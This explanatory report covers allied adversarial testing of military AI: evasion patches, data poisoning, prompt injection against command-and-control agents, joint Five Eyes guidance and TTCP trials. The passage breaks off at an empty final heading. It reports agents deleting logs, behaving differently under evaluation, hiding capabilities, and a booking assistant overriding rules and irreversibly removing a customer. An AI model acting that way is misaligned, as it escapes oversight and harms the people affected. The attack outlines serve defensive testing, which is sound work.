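# Five Eyes and NATO cooperation on adversarial testing of defence AI

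## What allies can share when they test military AI by attacking it

Adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, means attacking a system as an enemy would to find out how it fails. Armed forces now test artificial intelligence (AI) this way, including software that picks out vehicles in drone footage, steers a driverless truck or summarises intelligence reports for a commander. Governments do much of this testing alone and in secret, but they do some of it with allies, chiefly within NATO and the Five Eyes, a partnership of five English-speaking countries.

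*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation kept the colours when it ran Cold War simulations for the US government, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency formed red teams to probe classified computer systems. In exercises today, the red team attacks and the blue team defends.

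The 2025 paper *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* points out that red-teaming in AI has come to mean probing a large model for harmful outputs so that its developer can adjust the safeguards, whereas in cybersecurity it means staging an attack on an organisation that has to detect and respond to it. Military testing needs the cybersecurity kind, because military systems face real enemies. Majumdar and colleagues add that most AI red-teaming tests only the model and misses failures that arise once the model works with people, sensors and other software.

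### How attacking differs from measuring

In an ordinary performance test, testers run the system on examples like those it will meet in service and count the errors. The usual measures are accuracy (the share of answers that are right), precision (the share of alarms that are genuine) and recall (the share of real targets that the system finds). The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational testing of AI, lists these measures alongside robustness against adversarial inputs. The manual also requires an independent set of test data that the developers never see, so that they cannot tune the model to it.

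That precaution guards against an inflated score, but it doesn't show how a detector will perform against an opponent. A detector that finds 95 of 100 tanks in an independent set of pictures will probably do about as well on similar pictures that nobody has tampered with. An enemy, however, will look for a picture on which the detector fails and then try to make every tank look like it. Because an ordinary test estimates average performance, a good result provides little evidence about the worst case, which an adversarial test searches for. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) accordingly lists adversarial testing as a separate method.

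### Four kinds of attack

In an evasion attack, the enemy alters what a finished model receives, often very slightly, so that it gives the wrong answer. The attacker's problem fits on one line:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the input, such as a picture stored as a list of pixel values; y is the right answer, "tank"; f is the model; and L is the error, which grows as the model's answer moves away from y. The attacker chooses the change δ, which can be no larger than ε. If ε allows each pixel to shift by 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, most people will notice nothing. One quick method computes whether lightening or darkening each pixel raises the error, then shifts all the pixels at once, each in the direction that raises it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, traces this method to work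 by Goodfellow and others. Stronger attacks repeat the process many times.

An attacker on a battlefield cannot edit the pixels inside an enemy drone, so they have to change what it sees with paint, netting or a printed sheet. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, optimised such patterns against an open-source detector and printed them, one as a sheet of about 119 by 84 centimetres for a car's roof and others as long strips to lay around the car. In simulation the strips did best, cutting the detector's confidence that an object was present by 85.51% on average. Outdoors the roof sheet did better, and the detector's score fell to between about a fifth and a third of its normal value. A tester who relied only on the simulation would have picked the wrong layout. The experiment used civilian cars and assumed an attacker with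 full knowledge of the model. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for NATO air forces, gives the military examples of an autonomous weapon that mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy one and a system that labels an enemy jet a bird.

Data poisoning happens earlier, while the model is still learning. The attacker adds altered examples to the training data, sometimes with a visual trigger, so that the finished model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, tested this on detectors of military vehicles in *AutoDetect* (2025). They pasted a small patch into a share of the training pictures and relabelled the objects in them as military trucks. With 30% of the pictures poisoned, at most 28.9% of patched test pictures fooled the older of two detectors. With 40% poisoned, the maximum rose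 to 52.2%, but the detector's score on clean pictures had by then dropped from 94.2 to 71.5 out of 100, which its owner would notice. In many runs, clean pictures were mislabelled about as often as patched ones, so it is hard to say how much the patch itself contributed. In NIST slides on generative AI, Vassilev puts the poisoned share that can induce failures far lower, at about 0.001%. The two figures concern very different models and training sets, so the higher one should not reassure anyone who trains on text from the open web.

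Prompt injection is an attack on language models, which receive their instructions and the material they read as one stream of text. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in that material, either by typing it in directly or by planting it in a document or web page that the model will open later. The attack does more harm when the model can also act, for example by sending emails or calling other programs. In June 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) takes Agent Network as its opening case. An enemy who knew that such agents read intercepted messages could write one that tells them to leave a certain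 unit out of the summary. The Department's 2024 test manual does not apply to generative AI until procedures are more mature.

An attack on sensors or navigation can work even if the model has no flaws. A laser can blind a camera. Jamming drowns a satellite-navigation signal in noise, and spoofing replaces it with a false one, so that a drone miscalculates its position and flies to the wrong place. To reproduce these attacks, testers need transmitters, open land and permission to interfere with radio signals, and not every ally has these readily available.

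### Why an attack on one model matters to the owner of another

An enemy seldom has a copy of the model he wants to defeat, but he may not need one, because attacks often transfer, meaning that an attack built on one model also works on another. In the usual procedure, as Vassilev and colleagues describe it, the attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, builds an attack using full knowledge of how the substitute works, and then uses that attack on the real target. Researchers have found that different models for the same task tend to have partly overlapping boundaries between classes, which seems to explain much of why attacks transfer. Attackers who can query the real model have another method, which in recent work takes fewer than a thousand queries, but an enemy could not query a missile seeker that many times without capturing one.

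How well an attack transfers from one model to another depends partly on the target's vulnerability and the complexity of the substitute model used to design the attack. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) gives a strong example of transfer. Vehicle camouflage designed against two detectors reduced a standard measure of detection precision by at least 47.1% on other detectors. Detection confidence also fell when the patterns were projected onto physical models and photographed with a phone, but this tabletop test cannot replace a test on a vehicle in the field.

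If one ally discovers a painted pattern that hides a truck from its own drones, a second ally has good reason to try the pattern the same week, even if its drones carry a different detector. If the pattern leaks, the enemy can also try it on both fleets without access to either model. The allies' models are likely to overlap. Liezenga and colleagues observe that military developers increasingly start from open datasets and pretrained models because building everything themselves takes too long. A leaked weakness may also stay open for some time, because repair is slow. Vassilev and colleagues recount a long run of published defences that stronger attacks soon broke. Retraining a model on adversarial examples is one of the few remedies that has lasted, but it takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

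Most of what allies do together depends on the distinction between methods and findings. A method is a way of attacking or measuring that people can use on many systems. Woo and Lee published theirs in full, including the weights in the formula that keeps a pattern smooth and printable. A finding is a specific weakness in a specific system, along with the details needed to reproduce it, including the version of the model, the pattern itself, and perhaps the altitude and light in which it works. The two can overlap, because a pattern that defeats an open detector is already part of a finding about any weapon whose makers started from that detector.

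### Who the allies are

The Five Eyes is the intelligence and security partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their defence laboratories do research together through The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP). *The Technical Cooperation Program*, a page by Australia's defence science organisation (DSTG), gives its purposes as sharing ideas, harmonising programmes and avoiding duplication, and puts the number of scientists at about 1,000. *Five Eyes science and technology*, from Britain's defence laboratory (Dstl), describes a group of over 2,000 scientists from the same five nations, which have worked together for almost 70 years. This is probably TTCP under a newer name, because slides from the MHSRS, a US military health research symposium, use the label "Five Eyes S&T" for the TTCP memorandum.

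NATO is the mutual-defence alliance of 32 North American and European states. Its Science and Technology Organization (STO) runs research groups that member nations staff. AUKUS is the pact that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in 2021. Its first part concerns nuclear-powered submarines, and its second, Pillar II, covers advanced technologies, including AI and autonomy.

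| Country | Five Eyes and TTCP | NATO | AUKUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | yes | yes | yes |
| United States | yes | yes | yes |
| Australia | yes | no | yes |
| Canada | yes | yes | no |
| New Zealand | yes | no | no |
| The other 29 NATO members | no | yes | no |

Only Britain and the United States belong to TTCP, NATO and AUKUS. Results shared among TTCP laboratories do not automatically reach Germany or Poland, and NATO studies do not automatically reach Australia.

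### Six things to share

Cooperation on adversarial testing can mean any of the following.

1. Advice is general guidance on which attacks to expect and how to organise a test. The NIST taxonomy is an example: it is free to everyone, and one of its authors works at the UK AI Security Institute.
2. Methods and tools are ways of attacking or measuring, and the software for them. Liezenga and colleagues took the patch for their main experiments from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source collection that *AVISE* (2026) lists among the tools for a wider range of AI systems. Their own detector of poisoned pictures needs only the training data, so an ally could run it without showing anyone the model.
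3. Test sites and data are the places and the examples that a test needs. Dstl hosts allies for experiments and trials. Data is scarcer: for want of a large public set of military pictures, the TNO team assembled one of 1,456 images.
4. Access to a system means that its owner lets an ally attack it. Australia might allow a British team to submit pictures to a detector and read off the labels, or it might hand over the model's parameters, which makes for a much harsher test and a much larger disclosure.
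5. Findings are the weaknesses themselves. A report that tells Canada which pattern hides a truck from a drone that both countries fly would be one.
6. Acceptance of each other's results means that one country relies on another's test and does not repeat it, for example when it buys a drone that an ally has already attacked. The Pentagon's AI office, in CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), names international allies among those to whom its assurance work should give justified confidence.

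Allies need not adopt these forms of sharing in order. Two governments can accept each other's certificates without exchanging findings. A host can lend its range to a visiting team without learning what went wrong with the team's vehicle. In wartime, a government may pass an urgent finding to a country with which it has never shared a tool.

Accepting an ally's test result looks like the easiest of the six, since it saves money and reveals little, but it relies heavily on the test. Richard and colleagues stress that a test examines one article under particular conditions, and that someone has to argue that the result applies to the system in the field. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind established methods. Agents that choose their own tools and keep a memory weaken all eight. An agent with a memory is a different test article from one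 week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change, so an ally that accepts last spring's result may be relying on a test of a system that no longer exists.

Findings are the hardest thing to share, and also the most valuable, because an attack that works on one model can work on another. If a government keeps a weakness to itself, an ally's detectors may remain open to the same attack, and a coalition may be relying on those detectors to identify friendly vehicles. But sharing the weakness increases the number of people who could expose it, and the government loses some control over a flaw it cannot quickly fix. The decision may not be the government's alone, since the developer has its own secrets to protect. *Safety Co-Option* notes that corporate secrecy about a model combines with military classification of its use. The Department of Defense cites both the 1995 TTCP memorandum and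 its directive on disclosing classified military information to foreign governments in the same reference list.

The public record only partly shows how far joint testing goes when the weaknesses it uncovers are classified and belong to one nation. Governments publish advice and announce trials, usually naming the participants but seldom giving the results. The lack of published results is weak evidence about whether partners shared their findings, because partners who exchanged them in secret would leave the same public record as partners who exchanged nothing.

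## What joint Five Eyes guidance says about red-teaming AI

The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries have published a good deal of advice on testing AI. The agencies are Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), New Zealand's agency of the same name, the Australian and Canadian cyber security centres, and the United States' National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Because they protect computer networks, they treat an AI system mainly as software that someone may break into or trick. Organisations do not have to follow their joint publications on AI.

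### Guidance from November 2023 to March 2026

The first document in the series is the UK NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which Britain and the United States led. When CISA (2023) announced it on 26 November 2023, 23 organisations from 18 countries, including Germany, Japan, Chile and Nigeria, had signed it. Companies such as Google, OpenAI and Palantir contributed. The guidelines are chiefly for "providers", meaning any company or public authority that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A defence ministry that commissions a target detector would count as one.

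The agencies ask providers to release a system only after "appropriate and effective security evaluation such as benchmarking and red teaming". Because of the words "such as", a provider could run benchmarks alone and still claim to have followed the advice. The agencies also recommend treating a major update like a new version, which implies testing it again before release. For tools, they link to six open-source projects, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox that the TNO team used.

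Two of the recommendations on test results are hard for a military user to follow together. The agencies want providers to tell users about known failure modes, let outside researchers look for weaknesses, and publish bulletins when someone reports one. They also list assessments of failure modes among the assets a provider has to protect, since an attacker could use them. A company that sells a chatbot can usually do both by fixing a weakness before publishing it, but an army that cannot quickly repair a detector has to choose between warning its users and keeping the flaw secret.

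On 15 April 2024 the NSA's AI Security Center released *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with CISA, the FBI and agencies from the other four countries. The guidance drew on *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, an Australian-led guide for users of AI that agencies in Germany, Israel and Japan had helped to write (CISA, 2024). *Deploying AI Systems Securely* was aimed much more directly at defence. It was written for defence contractors and the owners of National Security Systems, the computer systems the US government uses for intelligence, military and classified work (NSA, 2024). It covers AI that an organisation runs itself but that somebody else built.

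The agencies recommend testing at several points. After any modification, an organisation should check the model for vulnerabilities with "techniques, such as adversarial testing". Before a system goes live, the organisation should hire outside experts for audits and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in. Whenever it installs a new version of the model, it should run a full evaluation and confirm that the results are "within acceptable limits", which the agencies leave the organisation to set. The agencies also advise it to demand a threat model from the developer, describing who might attack the system and how. This would give an outside red team a starting point. The agencies support their advice on outside testers by citing a paper on red-teaming by Feffer and colleagues, whose title includes the phrase "Silver Bullet or Security Theater".

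In its announcement that April, NSA said it planned more guidance with foreign partners, on subjects including data security and "model testing and red teaming". The data security guidance, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), came next, on 22 May 2025. NSA (2025) lists as signatories three American agencies and those of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, but not Canada's. NSA recommended the sheet particularly to the Department of Defense and its contractors, while CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only "encouraged" them to review it.

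The agencies divide the life of an AI system into six stages and place adversarial testing in the fourth, "Verify & Validate", with the qualification "when appropriate and possible". The same stage includes formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. But they call for verification and validation each time new data or user feedback enters the model, so an army that retrained a drone's detector on fresh footage every week would have to repeat the tests every week. They also advise that, as a general rule, the output of an AI system should carry the same classification as its input. Under that rule, a red team's record of how a detector misread secret footage would also be secret, even if the attack came from an open-source library.

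In December 2025 the series was extended to operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power lines. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* lists *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* among the related publications. Armed forces depend on such equipment for fuel and electricity. Testers can seldom attack it while it is running, so they need a replica or a simulation.

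In March 2026, Australia revised its guidance on the AI supply chain, meaning the data, models, software and hardware that an organisation obtains from others. Agencies from Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-signed the revision, as did the NSA (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the additions include quarantining AI data and testing it before full adoption. This is a sensible precaution against poisoning, because it is easier to remove tampered pictures from a dataset than to remove their effects from a model that has already learned from them. The agencies refer readers to the NIST taxonomy of attacks and to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques, but the New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence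 and machine learning*, leaves each organisation to decide which measures come first.

### The May 2026 guidance on AI agents

The agencies discuss adversarial testing at greatest length in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and British centres wrote it with CISA and the NSA, as CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. An AI agent is a language model that has tools, a memory and permission to act without a person directing each step. The agencies note that agents already operate in the defence sector, and their guidance is for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure.

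The guidance advises organisations to use AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. A month later, the Department of War, to which the NSA belongs, launched Agent Network. The project is hard to reconcile with the NSA's advice, though the Department may have safeguards that it has not described.

The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with an invented case.

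| Risk category | What goes wrong | The agencies' example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job needs, or an attacker impersonates it | An attacker uses a procurement agent to change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure, for example because the system checks permissions only at start-up | An attacker enters a customer-support agent through a scheduling add-on and moves on to billing and refunds |
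| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or somebody tricks it | An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them |
| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | Overloaded agents pass on invented outputs, then pick a malicious tool that spreads false information |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace which component caused an action | Several agents together make an error in a payment or a record, and scattered logs hide its origin |

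The procurement case best shows why testers have to attack a whole system. An organisation gives an agent access to its finances, email and contracts so that it can deal with suppliers, and checks these permissions only when it installs the agent. Over the next few months, other agents begin to trust whatever the procurement agent sends them. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges, which let him alter contracts and approve payments. No alarm goes off because the logs record a trusted agent doing its job. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone with few rights gets a more powerful program to act for him.

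A red team could probe the language model inside this agent for weeks and find nothing, because the attack doesn't require the model to give a wrong answer. The weakness lies in the permissions and in the trust between the agents. Majumdar and colleagues describe this gap in model-only testing. To find the weakness, testers would need a working copy of the whole procurement system, including the minor tools, and permission to take over one of them. Inviting an ally to do the testing would therefore mean disclosing a lot about the system.

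The agencies recommend that developers use a sandbox, an isolated copy where an agent can do no damage, and run red-team exercises to find loopholes and unintended behaviour. They also suggest attacking several agents at once and "chaos testing", in which testers deliberately break parts of a system to see how the rest responds. They advise evaluators to base scenarios on likely threats and to vary the agent's autonomy, its tools, the presence of other agents and the timing of the test. For operators, they recommend regular penetration tests and "red team exercises specifically targeting agentic behaviours", but don't say how often. They also advise operators to start with limited permissions and widen or withdraw them based on continuous evaluation.

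Another of their suggestions is Best-of-N sampling, which means giving a model the same prompt several times and selecting the best of its answers. It is useful because a language model can answer differently each time. If an attack works with probability p on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it works at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will probably not work when a tester tries it once, but an enemy who tries it a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting through. When a red team reports a failure, the next tester therefore needs to know how many attempts it took.

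The agencies also concede that tests of agents are not yet reliable. They warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, and that some AI systems have concealed their capabilities. Results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which they say makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". They conclude that, until methods mature, organisations should "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly and plan deployments accordingly", and should prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency. On this advice, a clean red-team report does not justify letting an agent take actions that can't be undone, such as sending a convoy down a road where it could be ambushed.

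In July 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) urged organisations to review the guidance, and in August an incident gave it another reason to do so. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that someone had asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. No attacker was involved, so a red team that only imitated an enemy would have missed this. That is a good reason for the agencies to include unintended behaviour in their advice on red-teaming.

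### What a tester would still have to work out

A Canadian team following the May 2026 advice to red-team an agent that orders spare parts for the army would first have to write its own test cases. The procurement example shows what kind of attack to try, but a test case also specifies the starting conditions, what the attacker controls, each step of the attack and what counts as success. The catalogues of attack techniques and the open-source tools help with individual steps. A team testing a drone or a driverless truck would get less help, because the agencies wrote about computer systems. The 2023 guidelines, the 2024 deployment sheet and the 2026 agent guidance give no instructions for testing against printed camouflage, lasers or jammed satellite navigation.

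The team would then need a more specific pass mark than "within acceptable limits". If an attack fails in all 300 independent attempts, the team can be 95% confident that it works less than 1% of the time. Lowering that limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 failed attempts. Someone still has to decide what success rate the army will accept. The calculation also covers only the attack the team tried, and a real enemy will change his method after a failure.

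A red team would find little in the guidance on how to format its results. In 2023 the agencies recommended bulletins with "detailed and complete common vulnerability enumeration", which refers to the public system for labelling software flaws. Such a label suits a bug in a particular version of a program better than it suits an agent's weakness that appears in three runs out of a hundred and depends on what the agent has in its memory. An army would also be unlikely to enter a flaw in a secret system in a public register.

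Finally, the team might want to warn Australia, which could be using a similar agent. The May 2026 document encourages organisations to "share evaluation findings" and to pass intelligence to "trusted partners", but it doesn't establish a way for governments to do this with each other. The deployment sheet of April 2024 ends with separate contact details for each country, most of them for reporting incidents. A weakness that a red team discovers before anyone has exploited it is not an incident. The agencies may well exchange such findings over secret networks, which a public leaflet would have no reason to mention. But an outside contractor with only the published guidance could only report the weakness to its own government and hope that the warning reached Australia.

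### Is general advice enough?

Anyone can read public guidance, including small suppliers with no security clearance and civilian developers whose models armed forces reuse. If those developers remove a flaw, it never reaches the military users of their models. UK NCSC described the 2023 guidelines as a "global, multi-stakeholder effort", and Lindy Cameron, its chief executive at the time, had warned against trying to add security to AI systems as an afterthought. Because the documents contain no secrets, governments could include Nigeria or South Korea without weighing what each might learn. The documents also provide common terms, so a tester in Wellington who reports an "indirect prompt injection" can expect a colleague in Ottawa to understand the term.

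The objection is that the advice lacks the detail needed to make results comparable. Two allies can both follow it, yet one might try 20 attacks on its agent, once each, while the other tries 2,000 attacks, a hundred times each. Both could truthfully say they had red-teamed the agent before deployment, but neither could safely rely on the other's word. The advice also has little influence on an organisation that finds it inconvenient, and in the 2026 guidance the agencies even tell readers not to rely on it "in any particular circumstance". A government can make a recommendation compulsory by writing it into a contract, but it has to draft the requirement itself. The NSA and its partners hinted at this option in 2024 when they suggested considering security requirements at the contract stage.

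The agencies have a reasonable case against setting a common pass mark. A failure rate that is tolerable in a hospital's appointments agent might be disastrous in an air-defence centre, and a common number would give false comfort while testing methods remain as unreliable as the agencies admit. These reasons do not apply to reporting. Allies could agree now on what a red-team report should record, such as the system version, the attacker's access, and the number of attempts and successes, and on which office in each country should receive it. They could do this without settling how much failure is acceptable or publishing any findings.

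## Two trials in Australia in 2023, the TTCP AI challenge and TORVICE

Defence scientists from Five Eyes countries gathered twice in Australia in 2023 to test machines under stress, a more direct form of cooperation than the public advice from their cyber security agencies. The AI Strategic Challenge at Jervis Bay was a TTCP event for scientists from all five countries. In TORVICE (Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment), Australian scientists attacked driverless vehicles from Britain and the United States on a range in South Australia. TORVICE began as a project between the US Army and Australia, but by 2023 it came under AUKUS, which does not include Canada or New Zealand.

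### How TTCP agrees on work, and who keeps the results

TTCP dates from 25 October 1957, when the American president and the British prime minister declared that national self-sufficiency in defence was out of date. Canada joined them immediately, Australia in 1965 and New Zealand in 1969. According to the programme's rulebook, *Policies, Organisation and Procedures in The Technical Cooperation Program* (2009), the five countries' heads of defence research, called the Principals, govern it together, meeting once a year and deciding unanimously. In 2009 they had eleven groups under them, for fields such as sensors, electronic warfare and land systems, but none for AI. Each group sets up technical panels for continuing work and action groups for single problems. Action groups generally last no more than two years, according to *The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP)* (2012), a U.S. Department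 of Defense instruction to American staff. Scientists in the national laboratories do most of the research and share it through TTCP.

Suppose Britain and Australia both want to test drone detectors against camouflage. Their representatives in the relevant group compare the two national programmes and agree to divide the work or hold a joint trial. They can go ahead on their own authority, subject to review by the Principals. Most TTCP collaboration works this way. Each country pays its own costs, accepts the risk to its own people and equipment, and can drop out, because it has committed only to "best efforts". Often one country lends a test range and several bring their technology to it. Two or more members that want something more binding can sign a Project Arrangement that sets out the objectives, the division of work and the security rules.

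Lending equipment takes longer. In 2009 the United States typically needed three to six months to process a transfer, and software could count as equipment. A British team that wanted to attack a copy of an American detector in its own laboratory might therefore have waited six months, a long time for a model that its developers retrain every few weeks.

Members also have to exchange information of roughly equal value, but only across the programme as a whole. In return for a red-team report, for example, New Zealand could offer its work on materials or ships. Who may pass results on depends on who produced them.

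| Kind of information | Who receives it | Who can release it to others |
|---|---|---|
| Background: a country produced it outside the joint activity | The countries taking part, and normally all five | The country that supplied it |
| National foreground: one country produced it during the activity | All the countries taking part | The country that produced it |
| Joint foreground: several countries produced it together | All the countries taking part | Those countries, if every one agrees |

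If British and Australian teams discover together that a printed pattern hides a truck from an Australian detector, the finding is joint, and Australia can stop Britain from telling Germany. If the British team discovers it alone, the finding is British, and Britain has to tell Australia but on the face of it could tell Germany too. Britain could not pass on anything Australia had revealed about the detector for the test, because that is Australian background information. But a pattern can be useful without an explanation of why it works, so the detector's owner has less protection than it might expect. A cautious owner would settle who may share the findings in a Project Arrangement before letting an ally attack its system.

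National law applies in addition to these rules. TTCP members can normally exchange information up to SECRET, and up to TOP SECRET if the countries supplying it agree. American officials may share classified information in TTCP only when this is clearly in the best interests of the United States, and they must record both disclosures and refusals. Under the 2012 instruction, TTCP covers research, prototypes and military systems "in the generic sense", but not the development of specific ones. A weakness in an experimental target detector clearly falls within that scope. A weakness in the seeker of a missile already in service would probably have to be shared through another channel. The instruction was due to lapse in August 2022 unless the Department renewed it, and the rulebook is even older, so some details may have changed.

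### The AI Strategic Challenge at Jervis Bay

Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG) hosted the challenge at HMAS Creswell, a naval base on Jervis Bay in the south-east of the country. More than 150 defence scientists came, and DSTG's *AI technology rises to the challenge* (2024) describes a programme of live experiments and demonstrations in five streams. DSTG named four of them:

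- detecting and identifying objects "at the tactical edge", which means on small computers that a drone or a soldier carries;
- cooperative use of shared resources on the battlefield;
- helping soldiers on foot to understand what is around them;
- adversarial AI.

Chris Shanahan, who directed the experiments, told the Australian Department of Defence (2024) that they aimed "to put AI solutions under stress in a representative operational environment" and to find their strengths and weaknesses. This is close to a definition of adversarial testing, though heat, dust, a weak radio link or a confused user can also stress a system. Robert Hunjet, who leads DSTG's work on AI and quantum information, listed "performance under adversarial conditions" among the subjects that the five countries wanted to examine together. The name of the adversarial stream could refer to attacks on AI or to an enemy's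 use of AI, but Hunjet's remark suggests that the stream at least partly concerned attacks on AI.

Because the five streams shared a site, the adversarial team could have tried its attacks on the other teams' detectors. A detector that runs on a drone's own small computer is a natural target because designers often have to simplify the model to make it fit. DSTG has not reported whether any team attacked another's system or only its own. Its photographs show an eBee TAC drone, a project called Multimodal Edge 4, some uncrewed vehicles from a project called SWARMS, and officers from several services watching. The officers' presence affects the kind of weakness the scientists could find, because an officer may not recognise when the software's output is unreliable, whereas its developer would.

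The department and DSTG published almost the same article a day apart in January 2024. Neither version reported a result, gave the number of attacks, or identified the systems that withstood them or the fifth stream. No technical paper from the adversarial stream appears to be public. Under TTCP's rules, any participating government could block the release of a joint result to outsiders, so publication would have been difficult even if the weaknesses were minor.

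### The AI work that TTCP publishes

TTCP has been much more open about AI that defends computer networks. It runs a series of public contests, the CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) challenges. *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), a review of the field, lists the first three, with public code for the second and third. A fourth followed in 2024, and *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) describes how it works.

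The contest takes place in a simulated military network. An attacking program, the red agent, starts in a contractor's undefended network and tries to spread. When it gains a foothold in another part of the network, another red agent becomes active there. Five defending programs, the blue agents, each guard one section and can observe only that section. They receive some false alarms and miss some real intrusions. A blue agent can analyse a computer, remove malicious software, set up a decoy or restore the computer to a known good state. Restoring takes five time steps, during which the agent can do nothing else, and disrupts the computer's users. These simulated users, the green agents, try to work throughout, and the defenders lose points when the users cannot reach important services or when the attacker takes over a machine.

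The scoring matters because a defender that cut every connection would keep the attacker out but also stop the army from working. The environment gives allies a common test with defined starting conditions and a defined measure of success. The May 2026 guidance on AI agents includes no such test. Laboratories in Ottawa and Canberra can test different defenders in the environment and compare scores without showing each other the defenders.

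The red agents, however, attack the computers and not the neural networks that defend them. A real attacker who knew that an AI was defending the computers might try to mislead it, for example by setting off alarms on healthy machines so that it kept restoring them and disrupted its own side. A good score in the standard contest is little evidence that a blue agent would resist this. To find out, testers would have to write a red agent that studies the defender.

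Dudman and Bull, of the British company Riskaware, used the fourth challenge to address a practical limitation of these defenders. Developers normally build such an agent to fit one network exactly, so adding a few computers means redesigning and retraining it. Riskaware's version turns the alarms into a graph of the network and compresses that graph into 70 numbers, whatever the network's size. The agent then picks one of five general actions, such as re-imaging "the most compromised host", and a separate step works out which computer that is. In simulation, these agents defended as well as the standard kind and used their actions more efficiently. One trained agent could also guard several network sections of different sizes. This could make it easier for one ally to lend a defender to another, but the same trick might then work against every copy.

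### TORVICE begins at Woomera

TORVICE involved a physical machine. In 2016 engineers from TARDEC, the US Army's vehicle research centre, took a modified Jeep Wrangler to the Woomera Test Range in South Australia and operated it from Michigan. *Using long-distance control, Army tests robotic vehicle along challenging Australian terrain* (Aliotta, 2016) describes a joint programme with DSTG that began in 2015. The Jeep ran the US Army's autonomy software, and an Australian satellite system carried data between the moving vehicle and the control station. Woomera suited the work because it is remote, with little radio interference and many long unpaved roads.

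Before DSTG's red team started work, the engineers needed to know how the Jeep drove when nobody was attacking it. If a vehicle leaves the track four times in a hundred kilometres without interference and six times under jamming, jamming accounts for about two of the six. Without the first figure, a tester might attribute all six to jamming or to the rough road.

The satellite link alone made the baseline difficult, because it added a delay of about one second between Australia and the United States. David Conger, who led TORVICE for TARDEC, said that a delay of 100 to 300 milliseconds already makes direct remote driving much less effective. At 40 kilometres an hour, a vehicle covers about 11 metres in one second, so an operator who sees a rock 10 metres ahead cannot steer around it in time. Conger concluded that remote operation over such a distance needs at least some autonomy in the vehicle.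 Keith Briggs, another TARDEC engineer, reported that the Jeep's route-finding had worked and the vehicle had reached useful speeds with few operator interventions, though the team was still reviewing the data.

The trial also exposed a weakness in the vehicle's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The lidar was good at detecting things that stick up, such as rocks and trees, but had great difficulty detecting holes and ditches early enough for the vehicle to stop. An enemy who knew this could exploit it without electronics by digging a trench across the road. Conger noted that car makers had not solved the problem, because they assume that roads have no serious holes.

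Three DSTG groups used the same trial to prepare for later attacks. They watched the Jeep from a reconnaissance aircraft and a drone and recorded electronic warfare data without interfering. TARDEC planned a second phase for autumn 2017, in which red teams would look for cyber weaknesses, and it hoped to bring in the US Army's specialists on navigation and weapons. The governments' accounts of the 2023 trial do not describe how that phase went. Paul Rogers, TARDEC's director, said driverless supply vehicles would be "a non-starter" if an enemy could stop deliveries of water, fuel and ammunition just by falsifying GPS signals.

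### The attacks at Cultana

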